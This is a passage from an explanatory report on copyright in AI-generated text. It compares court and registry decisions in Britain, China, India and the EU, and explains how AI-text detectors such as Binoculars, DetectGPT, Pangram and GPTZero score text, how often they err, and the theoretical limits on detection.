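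The word "arrangements" is also vague, because it could cover the work of the developer, who built and runs the model, or that of the user, who may have typed only five words. This ambiguity hasn't caused much trouble so far, partly because developers don't seem to want the copyright. OpenAI told the government that it does "not claim copyright over generated outputs."

On March 18, 2026, the UK government proposed removing the section 9(3) protection unless evidence of its value emerges. In its consultation, 78% of the online respondents who answered the relevant questions opposed keeping the rule. Most responses came from the creative industries, so that figure mostly reflects their views. A better reason for the government's proposal is the lack of evidence that anyone uses the rule. However, 41% of those who answered a question about their own organization expected repeal to hurt it,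 most often by causing confusion. The law firm RPC, in *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*, calls removal "likely," but section 9(3) remains in force until Parliament changes it.

Repealing section 9(3) would affect text more than music or film. British law protects sound recordings regardless of creativity, so even a recording of birdsong qualifies. After repeal, the novelist could still own an audiobook recording of a machine-written story, and a publisher could own the typographical layout of the printed edition, but anyone could retype the words and sell them.

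### China's search for intellectual input

China has no special rule for computer-generated works, so its courts apply ordinary copyright law to what the user did. Their first two important decisions concerned text.

In September 2018, the Beijing Film Law Firm (Feilin) published a report on court cases in the film industry. A copy appeared the next day on a Baidu content platform, according to China Daily's *Copyright concerning computer-generated content put to test* (2019), and the firm sued. The Beijing Internet Court held in April 2019 that copyright requires human involvement (*Civil Judgment (2018) Jing 0491 Min Chu No. 239*). It protected the report's text but not its figures, because software had made them, as Managing IP's *Can AI-created works be copyrighted?* explains. The US Copyright Office later made a similar distinction in *Zarya of the Dawn*, protecting Kashtanova's words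 but not the pictures made with Midjourney.

That December, a court in Shenzhen ruled for the technology company Tencent against another company, Yingxun, which had copied a short stock market report produced with Dreamwriter. WIPO's *Tencent Company v Yingxun Company* (2023) describes Dreamwriter as a writing assistance system. The court protected the report because Tencent's staff had selected the data, the templates and the conditions that triggered an article, and the court connected those choices to the finished wording.

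Lee (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Cases in China*, argues that the Beijing and Shenzhen decisions were quite similar, since both courts protected AI-assisted writing and attributed it to an organization. News reports had presented them as opposites, with Beijing denying copyright in AI creations and Shenzhen granting it. Lee's argument is persuasive, because the law firm in the Beijing case did win protection for its text. But the Dreamwriter decision is a poor guide to copyright in chatbot text, because a novelist who sends a chatbot a plot summary settles much less of the wording in advance than somebody who prepares a template for a stock market report.

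In *Li v Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court recognized Li's copyright in a picture he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Liu had used the picture to illustrate a poem called "Love in March, amongst Peach Blossoms." Li won because he had designed and refined the picture through several rounds of prompts and changes to the settings, according to *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The court saw "a certain degree of intellectual investment" in this process, as quoted in *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image* (The Decoder), but said that judges should decide future disputes case by case.

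Jason Allen made his image through repeated prompting, much as Li had, but the US Copyright Office refused to register it. The Office doubts that repeated prompting gives a user control over the output, while the Beijing court accepted it as evidence of the user's own aesthetic choices. The American test is harder to meet because a user can make many thoughtful choices and still leave most of the expression to the machine.

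Chinese courts have since been less willing to recognize copyright in AI-generated images. In 2025, a court in Zhangjiagang held that copyright does not protect images generated solely by entering prompts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright*. PYMNTS describes a judgment against a claimant who could not reproduce the original images with the same prompts and had little other evidence of creative choices.

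The Beijing Internet Court rejected a copyright claim from someone who had kept no records of how they generated an image. Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright* reports that the claimant instead offered a re-creation made during the lawsuit. The court called this an "after-the-fact simulation" and said that claimants must show their thinking, their prompts, and how they selected and modified the results. An appeals court upheld the decision, according to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Beijing Internet Court requires evidence of creative effort to claim copyright protection*.

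The court was right to distrust the re-creation, because it could show only that someone might have made the image that way, not that the claimant did. The Italian judge in the brainrot case gave no more weight to a reconstructed ChatGPT session. Failure to reproduce an output is much weaker evidence against a claimant, because a language model usually writes something different the second time, even when the user prompted it very carefully.

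Chinese judges don't expect everyone to keep such records. In another of its model cases, the Beijing Internet Court required platforms that remove content as AI-generated to give a reasonable explanation of how their algorithms classified it. According to the National Law Review, this applies particularly where asking the user for evidence of how they created the content would be unreasonable. Somebody who typed a short comment, unlike a novelist suing over a chapter, probably wouldn't have drafts to show.

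### India's author who "causes" the work

India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have provisions similar to Britain's, but courts have hardly tested them. India's 1994 provision defines the author of a computer-generated work as "the person who causes the ..." Stephen Thaler is now testing it with *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, the picture that US courts found had no author. His Indian application named his AI system DABUS as the author and himself as the owner.

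India's Registrar of Copyrights rejected the application on August 31, 2026, but found the picture original. Under the *Copyright Office Order* (2026), an original work must be created independently and show a minimal degree of creativity. The picture had a particular arrangement of shapes and colors, and nothing showed that it copied an earlier picture. The Registrar reasoned that "statistical processing and pattern recognition" describe how the picture was made and don't determine whether it is creative.

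This approach could let Britain resolve its contradiction, since it allows a work to be original even if no person chose its final form. But it isn't entirely consistent, because the order also requires the expression to originate from the author and show skill and judgment. *Originality Without Authorship* (Nanda and Subramanian, 2026) questions whether random variation inside a neural network can meet the Indian Supreme Court's standard, which refers to "careful consideration, discernment, and choice."

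The Registrar then asked who the author was. Thaler pointed out that a company can be the author of a film in India, so an author need not be human. The Registrar replied that companies are legal persons and DABUS is not. DABUS could not own or transfer a copyright, so Thaler could not have received the copyright from it.

Thaler himself met the test because he had designed DABUS, taken the photographs it learned from, chosen the thesaurus entries and sentences, written descriptions linking the words to the pictures, and started the process. The Indian Copyright Office invited him to name himself as the author, but he refused, arguing that this would credit him with a picture he had not directly created and might not have had the skill to make. He can still apply again with corrected details, according to BananaIP's *DABUS Can Create, but Can It Author?*. Instead he appealed, and the Delhi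 High Court scheduled the next hearing for March 2027, according to Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*.

The order gives less guidance on chatbots. Under it, owning or developing a system doesn't make someone the author of everything the system generates, so a chatbot company would have a weak claim to the novelist's ghost story. The novelist is the remaining candidate, but merely prompted a chatbot that the company built, whereas Thaler both built his system and supplied the material for this picture.

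Whether prompting is enough depends on which part of the order a court follows. The test in one passage is whether a person was the "initiator of the work," and in another it is whether they exercised "creative control" over it. Nanda and Subramanian object that the Registrar treated the two tests as the same, even though the US cases cited in the order, including the 1884 decision about Oscar Wilde's portrait, depend on creative control. Their objection is strong, because someone who types "Write me a ghost story" initiates the story but controls almost nothing in it. The Registrar also limited the decision to Thaler's facts and declined to rule on every form of AI-assisted work.

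### Europe's own intellectual creation

European Union copyright law does not protect works without a human author. A text qualifies if it is the author's own intellectual creation, meaning it reflects the author's personality through free and creative choices. Choices dictated by rules or technical needs don't count.

On February 13, 2026, AG München, a local court in Munich, applied this standard to prompts in *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen*. A man had used an AI system to make three logos for his website, and an acquaintance copied them. The two had previously argued about whether copyright covers AI output. The judge suspected that the lawsuit was partly motivated by academic interest but decided it anyway.

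The court accepted that prompting can make someone an author, but only if the creative elements in the prompts dominate the output so strongly that the whole is the user's own original creation. Giving many instructions isn't enough if they are general and leave the design to the machine, and neither is picking one result from several. The time, money and care spent are irrelevant. The claimant must prove the creative contribution.

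None of the logos qualified. The claimant wrote only a two-line description for the first. He wrote and tested a 1,700-character prompt for the second, but much of it was too vague to determine what the logo looked like. In effect, the prompt left the originality to the system, asking for a design that was "distinctly original, with clear evidence of creative interpretation" and allowing other colors "if you deem them a good fit." The court compared the prompt to a written commission for a human designer.

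The third logo, a handshake with a ringing bell, was the best test of whether repeated prompting can make someone an author. The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who checks and corrects the statue after each stroke. AG München found that he had mostly fixed mistakes, such as a finger of the wrong color, or made open-ended requests such as "make the bell look more artistic." Unlike a sculptor, he left the details of each change to the machine.

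The judgment comes from a low-level court and concerns logos, so judges elsewhere in Europe may take a different view of prose. Its test is more favorable to people who write prompts than the US Copyright Office's position is. A novelist who specified the content of every sentence, as in the prompt about Anna's cup and the six o'clock train, would have a much better argument in Munich than the man with the logos. But the model would still have determined the wording, and a judge might find that this outweighs the prompt's influence on the text.

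### The novelist's chapter under each rule

In all five legal systems, the novelist owns the third of the chapter that they rewrote, provided they can prove they wrote it. The outcomes differ for wording the model generated and the novelist left unchanged.

| Legal system | Who owns the text from a one-line request? | Who owns the text from long prompts, revised over many drafts? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody | Probably nobody, though the novelist may own a detailed sequence of events |
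| Britain | The novelist, if section 9(3) works as the government expects | The novelist |
| China | Probably nobody | Possibly the novelist, with records of the process |
| India | Unclear: the novelist started the process but controlled little | Probably the novelist |
| European Union | Nobody | The novelist, but only if the prompts dominate the output |

The novelist's actual prompt, a one-page plot summary, falls between the two columns. It probably isn't enough in the European Union, because it leaves the model to write the sentences. The novelist's claim is also weak in China, because they submitted the summary once and kept the output, without the repeated adjustments that helped Li. An Indian court might be more receptive, because the novelist supplied the plot for this particular chapter, somewhat as Thaler supplied photographs for his picture.

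The novelist is likely to own the whole chapter only in Britain. If a website copies three paragraphs there, it gains little by proving that a chatbot wrote them, because section 9(3) would probably give the novelist those paragraphs too. Proof would mainly shorten the term of protection. If Parliament repeals the section, the website could defend itself by showing that the paragraphs had no human author, and British courts would have to work out which sentences the novelist wrote.

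## How detectors judge whether a machine wrote a text

If no drafts or chat logs survive, the finished text may be the only evidence of how it was written. A detector computes a score from the words and compares it with a cutoff to classify the text as human or machine writing. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score, and they can classify the same passage differently.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) tests several detection methods on a passage by GPT-4, which was asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The passage began, "Dr. Capy Cosmos, a capybara unlike any other, astounded the scientific community," and went on to telescopes and black holes. Only the paper's own method, Binoculars, clearly identified it as machine-written. The researchers picked the passage to show a weakness in the other methods,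 so it is useful for explaining how detectors work but not for ranking them.

### Average surprisal

The simplest test feeds the text to a language model and averages the surprisal of its tokens. Researchers call this average the log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it)

Here L is the number of tokens, and Σ means adding up the values for all of them. Language models tend to choose words to which other language models also assign high probability, so a low average suggests that a machine wrote the text. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that this was the most common way in 2023 to detect machine text without training a detector on examples. The first version of the commercial detector GPTZero combined this average with "burstiness," a measure of how much the predictability varies through the text, according to *Technical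 Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024).

The capybara passage has a log-perplexity of 2.20 under a model called Falcon, which means that a typical token had a probability of about one in nine. This log-perplexity is well above the average for both the human and the machine texts that Hans and colleagues collected, so the test wrongly points to a human author. The word "capybara" was likely for GPT-4 because the prompt asked for a capybara astrophysicist, but it is unlikely under the detector's model, which is given only the reply.

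Detectors can also mistake a person's writing for a machine's when it is predictable. The US Constitution has a log-perplexity of only 0.67, meaning a typical token had a probability of about one in two, because language models have seen so many copies that they have largely memorized it. Contracts, thank-you letters and scientific abstracts can also score low because they are full of stock phrases, and once a phrase has started, the next word is easy to guess. A sentence like "She held her breath and waited" could look machine-like whoever wrote it. People writing in a second language may also use simpler and more common wording, which may be why commercial detectors in 2023 wrongly flagged many of their essays.

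No threshold can fix both errors. To catch the capybara passage, the detector would have to flag every text that scores 2.20 or less, including the Constitution and Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, which scores 1.00.

### DetectGPT

Mitchell and colleagues tried comparing a text with slightly altered versions of itself. Their method, DetectGPT, hides random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are missing, and a second model fills the gaps. It does this about 100 times. A language model then computes the log-probability of the original and of every altered version, and the score is the difference:

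d = log p(original) − average of log p(altered versions)

In practice, DetectGPT also divides d by the standard deviation of the altered versions' log-probabilities, which makes it slightly more accurate.

The reasoning is that a model's own wording is already close to the most probable wording under that model, so almost any change makes it less probable. People don't choose words by the model's probabilities, so changing their wording can raise or lower the probability. In the earlier example, a model continued "The dog chased" with "cat" (probability 0.659), "ball" (0.242) or "car" (0.099). If a machine wrote "cat," replacing it with "ball" lowers the log-probability by 1.0. If a person wrote "car," replacing it with "cat" raises the log-probability by 1.9. These differences add up over a paragraph.

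Researchers often measure a detector's performance by its AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On news articles written by a model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT reached 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of its kind.

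The capybara passage scored 0.14 on DetectGPT, just below the threshold of 0.17, so DetectGPT classified it as human-written. One likely reason is that DetectGPT works best when the model computing the probabilities is the one that wrote the text. Hans and colleagues used Llama 2 to compute them, because outsiders generally can't look up the probabilities a commercial chatbot would assign to a text. DetectGPT is also slow, since it has to score about 100 versions of every passage. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) introduced a faster version that doesn't need separate rewrites.

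### Binoculars

Binoculars deals with the missing prompt by estimating how surprising *any* continuation would be at each point in the text. It uses two closely related models, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Falcon-7B. The first computes the log-perplexity of the actual text. Then, at each position, the software takes all the tokens that Falcon-7B might have put there and computes their average surprisal under Falcon-7B-Instruct, giving more weight to the tokens that Falcon-7B considers likely. The average over all positions is the cross-perplexity, also on a logarithmic scale. If p stands for Falcon-7B-Instruct's probabilities and q for Falcon-7B's, then:

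cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ (over positions) Σ (over possible tokens v) q(v) × log p(v)

Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ cross-perplexity

Suppose the first model gives "cat," "ball" and "car" the probabilities above, and the second gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cross-perplexity at that word is 0.91. The ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.91, or 0.46, if the word is "cat," and about 2.5 if it is "car." Human-written passages typically average around 1, and machine-written ones average lower.

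The capybara passage scored 0.73, which implies a cross-perplexity of about 3.0. Its wording was surprising, but less so than the wording another model would be expected to produce in the same places. Hans and colleagues also scored some famous human texts:

| Text | Log-perplexity | Cross-perplexity | Score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.901 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara passage (GPT-4) | 2.20 | about 3.0 | 0.73 | Machine |
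| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | Machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | Human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | Human |

The ratio therefore corrects for unusual prompts but not for memorized text. Hans and colleagues reply that Binoculars estimates how likely a similar language model is to generate a text, and a language model could easily reproduce the Constitution. That describes the score fairly, but it also means the score is weaker evidence of who wrote a text.

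Hans and colleagues chose 0.901 because it classified the most texts correctly in collections with equal numbers of human and machine texts. At 0.75, Binoculars would classify the Constitution and the speech as human-written and still flag the capybara passage, but it would miss any machine-written text that scores between 0.75 and 0.901. At 0.95, it would flag Bob Dylan's song. The best threshold depends on which error does more harm, so a publisher deciding whether to accuse a novelist should use a lower one than a website filtering spam.

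### How these tests fare on newer models

Likelihood tests did well on many chatbots of 2023 but work less well on newer ones. An early sign came in March 2024, when Hans and colleagues found that their likelihood test, Binoculars, missed 58% of a small set of new GPT-4 texts, though only 3% of those by Google's Gemini.

*GPTZero* (Adam, Cui et al., 2026) tested the open-source detectors Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on texts by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. With thresholds set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, Binoculars caught 42% of machine-written essays, 22% of creative writing and none of the scientific abstracts. Fast-DetectGPT caught 33%, 22% and 4%, respectively. On abstracts, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.40, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to score machine-written abstracts as more human than human-written ones.

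Most of these researchers work for GPTZero, which competes with the free detectors. They also ran Binoculars with a pair of Llama 2 models instead of the Falcon models. They blame the poor results partly on the age of the models that compute the probabilities, so a newer pair might do better. Still, a "human" verdict from an old copy of Binoculars is weak evidence today that a person wrote the text.

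Researchers are still developing detection methods based on likelihoods. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdaDetectGPT* that log-probabilities alone can be a suboptimal basis for detection, and they add a component that learns from training data. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (November 2026) proposes another likelihood method.

### How Pangram learns from pairs

Pangram and the current GPTZero are trained classifiers, which are neural networks trained on many texts labeled human or machine until they usually predict the right label. They learn from these examples instead of applying a set formula such as the Binoculars ratio, so they can pick up any pattern that separates the two groups, including patterns that have nothing to do with authorship. For example, in one collection of scientific papers, the human texts were all in lowercase with stray spaces around the punctuation,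 while the machine texts had normal formatting. A classifier trained on that collection could score well just by checking for capital letters.

Pangram's developers reduce this risk by pairing texts. Emi and Spero started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. For each document they used, they had a language model write a "synthetic mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length. For an essay, they asked a model to suggest a title and then write an essay to fit it. Sometimes they also supplied the opening sentences so that the model would imitate the style. They removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay." Because topic and length are matched, the classifier has to rely more on how the text is written.

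Adding more random pairs stopped helping after about 40,000 examples for each type of text, because most were too easy. So Emi and Spero looked for hard ones:

1. Train a first classifier on about 360,000 examples.
2. Run it on the large pool of human documents and collect the ones it wrongly labels as machine-written.
3. Generate a mirror of each of these false positives, and add both texts to the training set.
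4. Train again, and repeat until the classifier stops improving.

The first classifier might mislabel a bland human-written restaurant review as machine-written. The next classifier trains on that review and a machine-written review of the same restaurant, so it must learn to distinguish them. In the company's own tests, this process cut the false positive rate on documents not used in training from 2.29% to 0.02%. It should be particularly useful for the plain, formulaic prose that likelihood tests misclassify.

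The mirrors are less representative of how novelists use chatbots, because they come from short, simple requests, while a novelist may give a chatbot pages of notes and revise the result for days. Trained classifiers also need regular retraining as new models appear. Emi and Spero predicted in 2024 that only Pangram would stay accurate as language models improved, but they were forecasting the performance of their own company's product, and Pangram has released several new versions since.

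### GPTZero's three labels

GPTZero calculated a 49.71% chance that the capybara passage was AI-generated when Hans and colleagues tested it in 2023. Adam and colleagues describe a version that works differently, giving each document three probabilities, for human, AI and mixed, and each sentence a probability that AI wrote it. The developers trained it on both tasks at once. They used only two labels for sentences, human and AI, because they had no clear definition of a mixed sentence. Sentence 4 of the ghost story, which the model drafted and the novelist rewrote, would therefore have to be labeled either human or AI.

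The AI label has three subtypes: text that a model wrote, text that a model wrote and software then paraphrased, and "polished" text, which a person wrote and a model then improved. To create polished examples, the developers gave models human documents with instructions such as "Improve the spelling and grammar in this text." They kept only results with a moderate number of character changes, because labeling a barely changed text as polished could teach the classifier to flag human writing, and a model could have produced a heavily changed text without seeing the original.

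GPTZero classifies AI-polished text as AI, but other researchers classify it differently. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* uses a collection called HART, which has separate categories for human drafts refined by AI and for AI drafts made to sound more human. One of HART's tests groups texts by who wrote the draft, so a human draft refined by AI counts as human. This grouping is usually better for copyright, since novelists keep their rights in a paragraph after a chatbot corrects the spelling. A GPTZero verdict of "AI" could therefore be correct by the company's definition even if a novelist owns every sentence.

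GPTZero changes low-confidence verdicts of "AI" or "mixed" to "human" because false accusations can harm writers. This policy is sensible for a school, but it means GPTZero labels some texts "human" only because the evidence of AI writing was weak.

### What "78% AI" means

A result of "78% AI" can mean at least two things. It may be the detector's confidence that the text belongs in its AI category, or the share of the text that it flagged. Adam and colleagues point out that a 50% score from a two-label detector could mean full confidence that half the text is AI-generated, or 50% confidence that all of it is. They added a mixed label partly to separate these meanings.

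Pangram's percentage is usually a share. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used Pangram 3.3, which divides a text into stretches called windows and labels each one. The study then computed:

AI percentage = 100 × (windows not labeled "Human Written" ÷ all windows)

Pangram reports the percentage of a text's windows that it flags, so a novel with 39 flagged windows out of 50 scores 78%. This score is not the probability that the novel contains machine-written text, which could be close to 100%. It is also not the share of words written by a machine, because a flagged window can contain both human and machine sentences, and windows where AI only assisted a human writer can count too.

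Even these shares are estimates. In *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, Las Vergnas (2026) ran Pangram on several versions of a text and found that sentences he hadn't changed fell in segments with different labels. He ran only a few trials and doesn't present them as a measure of accuracy. But they show that a segment's label isn't reliable for each sentence in it, which matters if a court wants to know who wrote a particular sentence.

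If 78% is a confidence score, it still isn't necessarily the probability that a machine wrote this particular text. Developers can calibrate a detector so that about 78% of the texts it scores at 78% are machine-written, but this holds only for collections like the ones they used. Suppose half the texts in the developers' collection were machine-written, and a publisher uses the detector on submissions of which only 5% are. Because machine-written texts are much rarer among the submissions, one that scores 78% has only about a 16% chance of being machine-written, assuming the detector otherwise works equally well on both collections.

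Labels in words can be just as confusing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used an older version of Pangram and combined its labels "Mixed," "Possibly AI" and "Likely AI" into a single "mixed" category. An article could therefore count as mixed because it seemed to combine human and AI writing or because Pangram's result was uncertain. The study also ran GPTZero on 1,000 of the articles, half of which Pangram had labeled as AI. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles. Pangram labeled 108 of these as AI and GPTZero labeled them as human, which could reflect GPTZero's more cautious policy as much as any difference in what the detectors can recognize.

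### A limit on every detector

Better training can't improve detectors indefinitely if machines write the way people do. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on every method that judges a text by its wording. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing, which is 0 if people and machines produce every possible text with the same probability, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

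Suppose people finish a sentence about what a dog chased with "cat" 50% of the time, "ball" 30% and "car" 20%, while a model chooses those words 65.9%, 24.2% and 9.9% of the time. A detector that flags every sentence ending in "cat" catches 65.9% of the model's sentences and wrongly flags 50% of the human ones. The gap is 15.9 percentage points, and no other rule gives a bigger one. The largest possible gap is called the total variation distance (TV), which is 0.159 in this example.

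At any threshold, then, the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most the TV. If a detector flags 1% of human texts and the TV is 0.2, it can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the "receiver operating characteristic" curve, and AUROC is the area under it. The area under the highest curve that the TV allows gives the limit:

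AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Detection is limited by how much machine and human writing differ statistically. Total variation distance (TV) measures this difference from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). A detector's AUROC is the chance that it rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. The best possible detector can reach an AUROC of at most 0.68 when TV is 0.2, and 0.875 when TV is 0.5. Catching 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

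This limit holds for any two sources of text, so it doesn't depend on how language models work. The prediction that detection will become harder also assumes that better models will write more like people and so reduce the TV. Sadasivan and colleagues admit that this is difficult to check, because there are too many possible texts to measure the TV directly. They instead grouped all tokens into five categories and found that larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, came closer to human text.

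*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further and argues that detection becomes impossible in the limit, because training aims to bring a model's output closer to human writing. That describes initial training reasonably well, but developers then train chatbots to give answers people like, which can move their style away from ordinary human writing. Mitchell and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, noting that DetectGPT still worked well on the largest models they tested. The assumption that better models write more like humans is therefore much less secure than the theorem.

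### More text can help

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accept the formula but argue that it is too pessimistic when there is more than one sample. If an account has posted hundreds of messages, a detector can judge them together. Small differences add up, so the TV between collections of human and machine messages approaches 1 as the collections grow. If the TV between single messages is 0.1, one message allows an AUROC of at most about 0.6, but enough messages allow almost perfect detection. The number needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so if the single-message TV falls by half, a detector needs about four times as many messages.

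In experiments, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. Longer passages also made detection easier.

The two results don't contradict each other, because one concerns a fixed amount of text and the other lets the amount grow. But the optimistic result assumes that the TV is above zero and that the best possible detector knows exactly how likely people and machines are to write each text, which no real detector does. The basic version also assumes that the samples are independent, while each sentence in a story depends on the ones before it. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the result to related sentences, but a detector then needs more of them.

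A detector can't always get more text from the same source. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) contrasts a chatbot, which anyone can prompt again, with a student who has handed in a single essay. A novel gives a detector plenty of material if one source wrote all of it, but in the ghost story the novelist's sentences alternate with the model's. Reading another 300 pages may show that a machine wrote some of the book, but it does little to settle who wrote a particular sentence, such as "She held her breath and waited."

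## How often detectors are wrong

The leading commercial detectors of 2026 rarely mistake a person's English prose for a machine's, but they can miss most of the text that a newly released model writes. Free detectors vary much more, and some flag nearly everything as machine-written.

Researchers usually measure false positive rates by running detectors on texts written before November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because a flag on such a text is almost certainly a mistake. Detection rates are harder to measure fairly, because researchers generally have to produce the machine-written texts themselves, using prompts that may not resemble what people ask chatbots to do.

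### Human writing that detectors flag

Detector companies advertise very low false positive rates. Turnitin, one of the most widely used commercial detectors, reports wrongly flagging fewer than 1% of documents and 4% of sentences, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). Pangram and GPTZero report a rate of roughly one in 10,000, according to *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026).

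Independent tests on academic writing support the claims for Pangram and GPTZero. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 abstracts published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* between 2009 and 2018. Pangram flagged one of them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither flagged any. The second result is weaker than it may seem, because a detector with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 306 texts.

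Published abstracts may also be unusually easy for these detectors to classify. Pangram's developers train it on human documents from before ChatGPT, which could include some of the same abstracts.

Admissions essays largely avoid this problem because universities don't publish them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to a US master's program in public policy, each with at least five short essays. Three of the six years studied came before ChatGPT could have had much effect, since the 2022 deadline fell one day after its release. The table gives the range of false positive rates over those three years.

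| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrongly flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed" with any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Both detectors did well when only their "AI" labels counted. Counting "mixed" labels too made the error rates many times higher, so a "mixed" label is much weaker evidence that someone used AI than an "AI" label.

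The rates per applicant are higher because every extra essay gives the detector another chance to make a mistake. The same thing happens when a publisher checks a novel chapter by chapter. If a detector wrongly labels 2.8% of human-written chapters "AI" or "mixed," an entirely human-written 30-chapter novel has a 57% chance of getting at least one such label, assuming the errors are independent. At an error rate of 0.1% per chapter, the chance is 3%.

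### When a new model appears

Detection rates are much less stable. Nakajima and Mizuno had language models rewrite 4,000 of the journal's abstracts. The models were 23 versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model first reduced an abstract to bullet points, then expanded these into a new abstract. The researchers trained their own detectors on the originals and rewrites, and set the thresholds to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

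Detectors trained on rewrites by the same model version caught a median of 99.9% of them. But people start using a new model before anyone can train a detector on it, so Nakajima and Mizuno also trained detectors only on a company's earlier versions. These caught at least 85% of the rewrites by each of 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026. For Meta's previous model, the figure had been above 99%.

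Accepting more false positives doesn't solve the problem. Even at a threshold that flagged 5% of human-written abstracts, the detection rate for Muse-Glimmer was only 14%.

Detectors can also miss text from older models. The ones trained on OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Copyright disputes can arise years after someone wrote the text, so a detector trained only on the latest models might miss a novel written with ChatGPT in 2023.

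A detector's age doesn't reliably show whether it still works. A detector trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (September 2024) caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8 (August 2026). One trained only on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward.

Vocabulary is a better guide. For each pair of models, Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each word appeared in the rewrites, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

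JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

P(w) and Q(w) are the two models' frequencies for the word w, and M(w) is their average. The divergence is 0 if both models use each word at the same rate and 1 if they have no words in common. A detector trained on one model tended to do worse on the other as the divergence increased, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer had the largest vocabulary shifts from their companies' earlier models. The correlation doesn't prove that vocabulary caused the failures, but a journal could use the measure as a warning that a detector might fail on a new model, because it requires only a sample of that model's writing.

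### Combining 23 detectors

An institution could try to keep up by running a separate detector for every model. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 of their detectors and flagged an abstract if any detector did, they caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites and an even larger share of every other model's. But they also flagged 11.9% of the human-written abstracts. Each detector wrongly flagged only about 1%, but they often flagged different ones. If their errors had been independent, together they would have flagged about 21%.

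That 11.9% reflects careless screening more than a limit on what detectors can do. When the researchers set one threshold for the whole group, it flagged only 1.1% of human-written abstracts and caught a median of 99.3% of each model's rewrites. The tradeoff was that it missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, though a single detector trained on all 23 models missed 33.8% of them.

Pangram has also accepted missing more AI text in order to wrongly flag fewer human writers. The version that wrongly flagged one abstract in 5,000 missed about a third of the rewrites overall. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's but 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's, even though the researchers counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram called it fully human-written. Pangram retired that version on September 30, 2026. Its successor may do better on Muse-Glimmer but will face the same problem with later models.

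Two free detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, did far worse. With thresholds that flagged 1% of human-written abstracts, Binoculars caught a median of 2.5% of each model's rewrites and Fast-DetectGPT caught 4.3%. GPTZero's researchers had reported similarly poor results for both detectors on scientific abstracts, and Nakajima and Mizuno's test suggests that those results weren't just due to bias against competitors.

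### Why companies' figures look better

The disagreement between companies and independent researchers about the leading detectors is mostly over what share of machine-written text the detectors miss. That share depends heavily on which texts they test.

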